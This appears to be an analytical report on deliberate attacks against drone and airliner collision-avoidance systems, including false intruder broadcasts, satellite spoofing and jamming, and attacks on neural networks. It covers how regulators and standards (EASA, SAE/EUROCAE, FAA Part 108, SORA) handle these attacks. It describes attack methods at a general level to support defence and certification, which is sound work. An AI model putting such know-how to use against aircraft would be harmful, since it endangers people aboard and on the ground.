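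Suppose a small planned area lies at the centre of a circle with a radius of 5 kilometres, where 1,000 people live per square kilometre. An outdoor event adds 5,000 people on a tenth of a square kilometre, which raises the circle's average density by about 6%, to 1,064. Under the same assumptions as before, a random crash would cause 0.0032 expected deaths, while a crash that an attacker directs at the event would cause about 0.15. SORA's limits on flights near large gatherings start at 40,000 people, so an event of this size would not by itself require stronger measures to contain the drone.

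Those containment measures may also fail in an attack. If a system that ends the flight when the drone crosses a boundary relies on the same satellite position as the autopilot, a false signal can make the drone appear to be inside the boundary after it has flown out. An independent position source would prevent this, and would also help with ordinary receiver faults.

JARUS deals with attacks in a separate document, the Cyber Safety Extension. It covers jamming, spoofing and hijacked radio links, according to Autonomy Global's *Securing the Skies*. The version published with SORA 2.5 has no new content, the leader of the responsible JARUS group wrote in a post reproduced by Unmanned Airspace.

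The UK CAA's *Guidance on Cyber Safety Objectives for Specific Category Operations* (2025) makes the extension part of UK SORA. Operators must analyse threats as part of their risk assessment. They must also keep flight logs, because some attacks are intermittent and hard to trace. At SAIL II, the operator declares that it has a suitable security policy. SAIL III requires evidence, and from SAIL IV upwards an outside body has to check the policy.

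Linking security to the SAIL keeps the burden on small operators low, and stricter requirements make sense for drones that routinely fly over cities. However, the SAIL reflects where the drone is supposed to fly. A fast drone that operates over farmland next to a stadium may therefore need only light security, although an attacker could do as much harm with it as with one that flies over the city. The threat analysis could correct this if it covers the places an attacker could reach with the drone.

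### What number to use for an attack

Neither the risk ratio nor the ground-risk formula is complete without the probability of an attack. For the example drone, accidents account for 3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per flight hour, which leaves 7 × 10⁻⁷ before it reaches SORA's ground target. If every successful attack sends the drone into a crowd, with 0.15 expected deaths, then the highest tolerable rate of successful attacks is

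$$\frac{7 \times 10^{-7}}{0.15} \approx 4.7 \times 10^{-6} \text{ per flight hour}$$

or about one in 214,000 flight hours. Analysts disagree about how anyone could show that the true rate is lower.

Some would estimate the rate of successful attacks from past incidents, as engineers do for engine failures. The result is in the same units as other risks, so a regulator can decide whether spending on security or on better motors would save more lives. Satellite interference has thousands of recorded cases to count. For rarer attacks, statisticians can still set an upper limit. If there has been no successful attack in $n$ flight hours, the rate is below $3/n$ per hour with 95% confidence, so about 640,000 hours without one would be enough here.

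However, this limit holds only if attackers keep behaving as they did while the hours accumulated. Spoofing of satellite navigation has risen so fast that an average over earlier years would have been badly out of date. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), guidance from the trade body for air traffic control organisations, calls interference "an evolving threat". A record without attacks is also weak evidence if nobody would have recognised an attack.

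Others prefer to score how hard an attack would be, using the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. They argue that difficulty can be assessed before any attack has happened, and that the score reflects the effect of a defence. An extra check on incoming signals, for instance, may force an attacker to buy better equipment or get closer to the aircraft. CISA's notice on TCAS II includes a simple score of this kind, with the false-intruder attack rated as complex and the suppression attack as easy.

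But a difficulty score can't be converted directly into a probability. An attack that scores twice as high could be half as likely or a thousandth as likely. The score also leaves out motive, and many easy crimes are rare because few people want to commit them. The effort required can fall sharply after the first success. For instance, anyone who obtained a copy of the software from the laboratory attack on TCAS II would be spared most of the work. The score also leaves out accidental sources, such as the likely one at Washington.

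Worst-case analysis assumes that an attack happens and examines the consequences, so analysts don't need to estimate how likely the attack is. Its supporters reason that an intelligent opponent looks for the weakest point, so a low average probability offers little reassurance, and designers should limit the damage whatever the odds. Analysts who search for the smallest errors that cause a collision take this approach, assuming an attacker who knows everything and makes no mistakes. The approach is useful for comparing designs, but it is a poor guide to whether an aircraft should fly, because almost any aircraft fails against a sufficiently powerful attacker. If airlines switched off TCAS II because of the worst case, they would lose its protection against the real intruder aircraft that crews meet every year. Analysts also have to decide how powerful the worst attacker is, which requires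 the judgements about effort that they had hoped to avoid.

These methods are probably most defensible when the analyst works backwards, as in the examples above, by calculating how often attacks would have to succeed to change the decision and then asking whether a rate that high is believable. For TCAS II, attacks would have to succeed in nearly half of all encounters under the stated assumptions, so keeping it on is right even if estimates of the attack rate are wrong by a factor of 100. For the drone near a crowd, one success in 214,000 flight hours could change the decision, and no current record or score can rule out that rate for a large fleet. The operator would do better to reduce the consequences by flying a smaller drone, moving the route so that the drone cannot reach the crowd, or adding a parachute with its own sensors.

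### When one attack affects many aircraft

All the calculations so far multiply a risk per flight by the number of flights. That gives the correct average even if the flights fail together, but it doesn't show how bad a single event could be.

A target expressed as deaths per flight hour does not distinguish between drones that crash independently and drones that all crash together at the same average rate. If 100 drones are in the air at once and each has a crash probability of 10⁻⁴ per hour, the expected number of crashes is 0.01 per hour. If the drones fail independently, two or more will crash in the same hour about once in 20,000 hours, and the chance that all 100 will is effectively zero. If they instead fail only when an attack on a shared weakness brings them all down, with a probability of 10⁻⁴ per hour, the average is still 0.01 crashes per hour, but all 100 crash together about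 once in 10,000 hours, which is less than 14 months of continuous operation.

When drones fail independently, the operator also has time to react. After one unexplained crash, the operator can ground the rest of the fleet and look for the fault. If a false signal or a bad software update reaches every drone at once, the first crash doesn't give the operator enough warning to ground the others.

Backup equipment protects less well against an attack than against independent faults. Suppose a drone has two satellite receivers, and each loses its position on one flight in 1,000. If the faults are independent, both fail on one flight in a million. A jammer blocks both receivers together, so if the drone encounters a jammer on one flight in 1,000, the second receiver barely reduces the risk of losing position. A camera or a radio beacon on another frequency would help more than a third receiver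 of the same kind. Similarly, when two airliners approach each other, each one's TCAS II normally provides some protection if the other's crew fails to respond, but a single transmitter within range of both could suppress the resolution advisories on both.

SORA gives little guidance on shared failures. It recommends examining them when several drones fly in relation to each other, as in a light show, but delivery drones on separate routes can also share software and satellite signals. An operator could limit the damage by installing updates on a few drones first and by using more than one kind of position sensor across the fleet. It could also automatically recall the other drones after an unexplained loss, since people may not decide in time. In Arizona, two delivery drones hit the same crane only minutes apart.

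## What regulators and standards ask for as evidence

An operator who has limited the damage an attack could do must still convince a regulator that the aircraft is safe. Manufacturers know what evidence to provide for ordinary avionics software, but most of the rules for collision-avoidance neural networks are still drafts. Machine-learning specialists and security specialists also follow separate standards, and both can fail to cover a false intruder aircraft.

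### Why code tracing does not work for a network

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, relies on tracing. Engineers write down what the software must do, divide each requirement into smaller ones, and link every piece of code to the requirement it serves. Reviewers follow the links in both directions to find unmet requirements and code that serves no requirement. The engineers also check whether their tests have run all the code.

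If a requirement forbids "descend" advisories below 1,000 feet, a reviewer of conventional code can find the line that compares the height with 1,000 and check that someone has tested it at 999 and 1,001. A neural network has no such line, and any of the roughly 13,000 weights in each ACAS Xu prototype network may affect any advisory. The network's code is little more than a loop that multiplies and adds, so a handful of tests can run all of it without showing whether the advisories are right.

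SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE are writing a standard for this problem. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, explains that the machine produces the low-level design and that people cannot trace this design directly to what the aircraft needs.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) gives as a further reason that trained networks violate DO-178C's assumption that the same input always produces the same output. This is wrong for a network with fixed weights, which always gives the same advisory for the same input. The paper is more convincing when it quotes an earlier report that calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". Training makes correct behaviour likely but not certain, so engineers have to measure how likely it is.

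Collision-avoidance networks are easier to certify than most because they imitate a lookup table, which serves as a detailed requirement. A safety net can make the network match the table at every grid point. A network that recognises aircraft in camera images has no such table. Christensen and colleagues cite a review of certification methods which concluded that none is sufficient at every level of criticality. Formal verification, in-flight monitoring and design restrictions each meet only some of the objectives.

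### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

EASA adjusts its expectations to how much a system does without people. In a September paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) says that Level 0 systems only process information and have no link to decisions, Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. A network that suggested a climb to an airline crew would be Level 1. A delivery drone that followed its own collision-avoidance advisories with nobody watching would probably be Level 3.

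The agency's main guidance is a 283-page concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024 and covers Levels 1 and 2. In it, EASA sets three security objectives. The applicant should identify the security risks that machine learning adds, document how the design reduces them, and verify that the protection works. The paper names three kinds of attack to consider:

- evasion, the use of small adversarial perturbations
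- poisoning, in which the attacker alters data to change the system's behaviour
- "oracle" attacks, in which the attacker sends many chosen inputs and studies the answers, often to prepare another attack

The paper notes that no commonly recognised protection has proved effective in all cases, and that protection may lose effectiveness faster than in conventional avionics. EASA therefore wants systems that fail safely when an unforeseen attack succeeds. It also does not let designers use the paper's extra safety measures, such as a backup system, to compensate for partly met security objectives.

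EASA can refer to the concept paper in the terms it sets for a particular certification project, which gives that applicant good reason to follow it. The paper is not binding by itself, and EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed guidance.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue that adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, the method researchers used to train the simulated drone policies. Comments closed on 12 August.

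Binding rules are further off. In November 2025, EASA issued NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA says the proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail. The Act leaves most of aviation to the sector's own rules, which have to take those requirements into account, so the NPA matters more to an aircraft designer than the Act does.

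Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the proposal as a first step that covers Levels 1 and 2, with a second planned for 2026. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the second is meant to connect the general framework to existing aviation rules. EASA's September paper lists neither the second proposal nor a final decision among its recent work. An autonomous delivery drone would therefore fall outside both the published guidance and the first proposal. However, Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists "detect and avoid" for drones among the uses EASA is considering.

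### The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard

The joint standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, would give manufacturers a recognised way to show compliance. It keeps DO-178C for the conventional parts of the software and adds a process for the learned part. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes this process as W-shaped. Engineers first design the model and validate it, then implement it on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again there.

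The first issue covers only models that learn from examples with known answers and stop learning before they enter service. The ACAS Xu prototypes qualify because they learned from the table, but the drone policies, which learned by trial and error, do not.

The draft standard limits use by the severity of a possible error rather than by EASA's levels of automation. Aviation engineers assign each function a development assurance level (DAL) from A to E, where A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous failures and C for major ones. The draft covers functions only up to level C. A network that could steer one aircraft into another would probably need a level above C, so the manufacturer could not use the standard unless another part of the system prevented the collision.

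In the August 2025 draft, the committee judged safety by whether the model reaches set performance thresholds, and it excluded information security. It had approved a new security subgroup that July. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee had aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but in late October its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. A separate report on information security was also a draft due that day, and one on reinforcement learning was due in June 2027.

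### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan for the agency's own work, so it imposes no duties on manufacturers. It separates systems that stop learning before approval from those that keep learning in service, and it favours starting with low-risk uses. It has no counterpart to EASA's levels and sets no test for altered inputs. Because the FAA intends to rely on industry standards where it can, the gaps in the joint standard matter in the United States too.

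| Document | Latest status in 2026 | Scope | Altered inputs | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, second issue | published | Levels 1 and 2 | identify attacks, reduce the risk, verify the protection | no, but EASA can apply it to a project |
| EASA concept paper, third issue | draft | adds Level 3 | builds on the second issue | no |
| NPA 2025-07 | proposal | Levels 1 and 2 | responds to the AI Act's requirements | not yet |
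| ARP6983 / ED-324 | draft | up to DAL C | performance thresholds, with security out of scope | no, a recognised method once regulators accept it |
| FAA roadmap | published | no fixed levels | no specific test | no |

### The airworthiness-security process

DO-326A (ED-202A in Europe) gives aircraft manufacturers a process for addressing deliberate attacks, and its companion, DO-356A/ED-203A, gives the methods. Both cover an aircraft programme from its start until certification, while EUROCAE's *Information Security Guidance for Continuing Airworthiness* (2020) covers aircraft in service. DO-326A/ED-202A now has a new edition, DO-326B/ED-202B. Papageorgiou (2026) reports in *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published* that EUROCAE has also issued answers to common questions about applying it.

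The cybersecurity documents have more regulatory force than the machine-learning guidance. In 2020, EASA added security objectives to its certification specifications for large aircraft and rotorcraft. Its guidance on meeting them, AMC 20-42, also applies to airborne systems that use machine learning. A separate set of rules, Part-IS, requires organisations such as airlines and maintenance companies to manage information security. These rules took effect in October 2025 or February 2026, depending on the organisation, according to Jones Day's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity*. Part-IS can help keep an attacker away from design files and maintenance computers, but it does not require testing how a neural network responds to a false signal.

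The security process has four main steps. Engineers identify the dangerous conditions an attack could cause, called threat conditions, and rate how severe each one is. They then judge how well the design protects against attacks that lead to these conditions, and either accept the remaining risk or reduce it.

### A false intruder, step by step

Consider a 36-kilogram delivery drone that learns of other traffic only from the positions aircraft broadcast. A collision-avoidance network chooses its manoeuvres and the autopilot flies them. An attacker sends a false broadcast that reports an aircraft where there is none. (A small drone that flies under SORA would follow that method's cyber extension where the authority requires it, but the reasoning is much the same.)

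To identify the threat conditions, the team starts with what the drone might do, because the same false broadcast can have very different results. The severity ratings here are illustrative.

| Threat condition | Severity |
|---|---|
| The drone turns into the path of a real helicopter | catastrophic |
| The drone leaves its route and hits a building or comes down among people | hazardous or catastrophic |
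| The drone dodges within its approved route and arrives late | minor |

The team rates severity without considering how likely an attack is. It rates the helicopter case catastrophic because the people aboard could die, even though the attacker would also need a real helicopter in the right place.

Protection against the two serious conditions is weak. The receiver accepts any well-formed broadcast because the messages carry no proof of who sent them. The tracking software rejects reports that don't form a plausible path, which stops crude attempts. An attacker must be within radio range but doesn't need access to the drone or a copy of the network.

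**Accept or reduce the risk.** The team cannot reasonably accept it, so it has to change the design. An obvious remedy is to ignore any intruder that a camera cannot confirm. But suppose the camera misses one real aircraft in ten and the drone's risk ratio is otherwise 0.05. With this rule, the ratio would become

$$0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.145$$

so the remaining NMACs would almost triple. If false advisories double the number of NMACs in attacked encounters, as in the earlier example, the rule would be worthwhile only if attackers interfered with more than about 5% of encounters, even if it stopped every attack.

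It would be better for the drone to respond to every reported intruder but restrict its manoeuvres when the intruder is unconfirmed. For example, it could use only manoeuvres that stay within a corridor the operator has already checked for buildings and people. This would largely turn the second threat condition into the third. For the helicopter case, the drone would need a second sensor to check that the airspace it is about to enter is empty. The team would then repeat the assessment and run simulations to check that the restrictions still leave enough room to avoid real aircraft.

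### Where the two reviews leave a gap

A security team that carries out the steps less thoroughly might show that nobody can load false software or alter the network's weights, but treat any well-formed broadcast as normal input and end its analysis at the receiver. The learning team would start with the data that come out of the receiver and use test data that describe real aircraft, so neither team would test a well-formed broadcast that describes a false aircraft.

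The joint standard's treatment of hardware encourages this division. In their presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE classify sensors and data links as "random hardware", which engineers expect to fail by chance and not because someone has fed it false signals.

Both reviews could then be correct and still miss the problem. When the drone turns away from a false intruder, the network has given the right advisory for the input it received, so a robustness proof would not reveal a fault. Neither would a check for unauthorized access to the drone's computers.

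The gap comes partly from vocabulary. As *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes, machine-learning researchers attribute unwanted changes in a model's output to both adversarial and ordinary causes. Aviation assigns the adversarial causes to security engineers and the ordinary ones to safety engineers. The security standards cover "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction", which normally includes forged data but excludes jamming and physical attacks. A careful security team should therefore trace a false broadcast through to the manoeuvre it causes, but the printed umbrella that drew in tracking drones would probably fall outside its remit.

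EASA's concept paper comes closest to closing the gap, because it puts security objectives and learning objectives in one document and its advice on verifying protection refers to adversarial test cases. But it describes evasion as a search for small perturbations, and adding a false aircraft is a large perturbation. A team that followed the description literally could test thousands of slightly altered encounters without ever including a false aircraft.

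Its method for estimating failure rates has a similar weakness. It starts from bounds on the model's average error over all inputs, adds a margin, and converts the result into a probability of failure. Like the robustness percentages for small-drone networks, this average is useful evidence about ordinary traffic but not about an attacker who seeks out the rare failures.

EUROCAE's report on AI and information security is a draft assessment of concerns, so it would not set requirements even after publication. The draft European standard *prEN 18282*, from iTeh Standards, explicitly covers adversarial examples and offers criteria for judging whether a protection is adequate, but it is a general AI standard with no particular provision for aircraft. No binding rule yet appears to require an end-to-end test in which engineers feed false traffic to the receiver and measure where the aircraft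 goes. The laboratory work on TCAS II suggests that the receiver part of such a test is feasible in a shielded enclosure, and a computer could simulate the flight.

### The US rule on drone flights beyond the operator's sight

In the United States, the FAA's proposed Part 108 would allow routine low-altitude drone flights beyond the operator's sight, but it was not final on 3 December 2026. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the legal deadline was 7 December and that the White House office that reviews regulations had held the final text since 10 July.

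Under the August 2025 proposal, drones would have to detect and give way to aircraft that broadcast their position by ADS-B or an approved portable device. A crewed aircraft that does not broadcast would in some circumstances have to give way to the drone. The exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving an airport or heliport, flights in the controlled airspace around busier airports, and flights over the most densely populated areas. In the last two cases, the drone would also have to detect aircraft that do not broadcast.

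The proposal would also set cybersecurity requirements for operators, who would need policies to protect their networks and data from unauthorised access, and for manufacturers, who would have to protect the aircraft's systems from electronic interference. Manufacturers would declare that a drone meets standards the FAA has accepted, instead of obtaining a type certificate. The quality of the evidence would therefore depend largely on those standards, including whether they cover false traffic.

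A drone could meet the detection requirement and still be open to the attack in the example, because broadcasts could be its only source of traffic data away from the busiest areas. A spoofed satellite signal could also mislead the drone indirectly, by causing a real aircraft to broadcast the wrong position. A second sensor would help in both cases but would add weight and cost to every drone.

### Industry and its critics on cost and sufficiency

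Drone companies have mostly complained about delay. In FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*, Keller Cliffton, head of the delivery company Zipline, said that investors need certainty about regulation. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, replied that the department had taken longer because it wanted to avoid tying the rule to technology that may soon be out of date. He also expected the final rule to be close to the published proposal.

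Because sensors improve quickly, it makes sense for rules not to prescribe a particular technology. A rule can still require a result, for instance that one false broadcast must not be able to send a drone outside its approved area. Manufacturers could then choose the cheapest protection that works.

Much of the opposition concerned which aircraft should give way. The first consultation drew roughly 3,100 comments (AVweb, *FAA Declines Extension for Part 108 Comment Period*), and more than half addressed right of way (AVweb, *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*). A pilot whose aircraft has no transmitter would have to spot a small drone in time to avoid it, which is difficult even without signal interference. The GAO later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

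Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reports that the delivery company Wing and the manufacturer Robinson Helicopter also disagree about whether to keep low-altitude traffic apart by planning separate routes in advance or by avoiding conflicts in flight. Advance planning is less exposed to false signals, because a broadcast cannot alter a route that operators agreed before take-off. But it works only among aircraft that share their plans, and a medical helicopter responding to an emergency may have no time to share its plans.

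*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* makes a different criticism of the machine-learning standards, which is that neither ED-324 nor NPA 2025-07 contains a test of whether the documents governing an AI system are structurally complete. Such a test might reveal that a section on hostile inputs is missing, but it could not show that the section's content is correct. A regulator would still need results from the working system to establish that.

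Requiring extra evidence costs money, and it also reduces safety if it delays equipment that would prevent accidents. EASA acknowledges that some AI applications improve safety in ways that conventional methods could not, and it wants the amount of evidence to match the risk. There is little reason to hurry the approval of a neural network for airliner collision avoidance, because exact compressed lookup tables can already do the job. There is more reason to move faster with a small drone that needs a camera to see aircraft that have no transmitters, because a lookup table cannot interpret an image.
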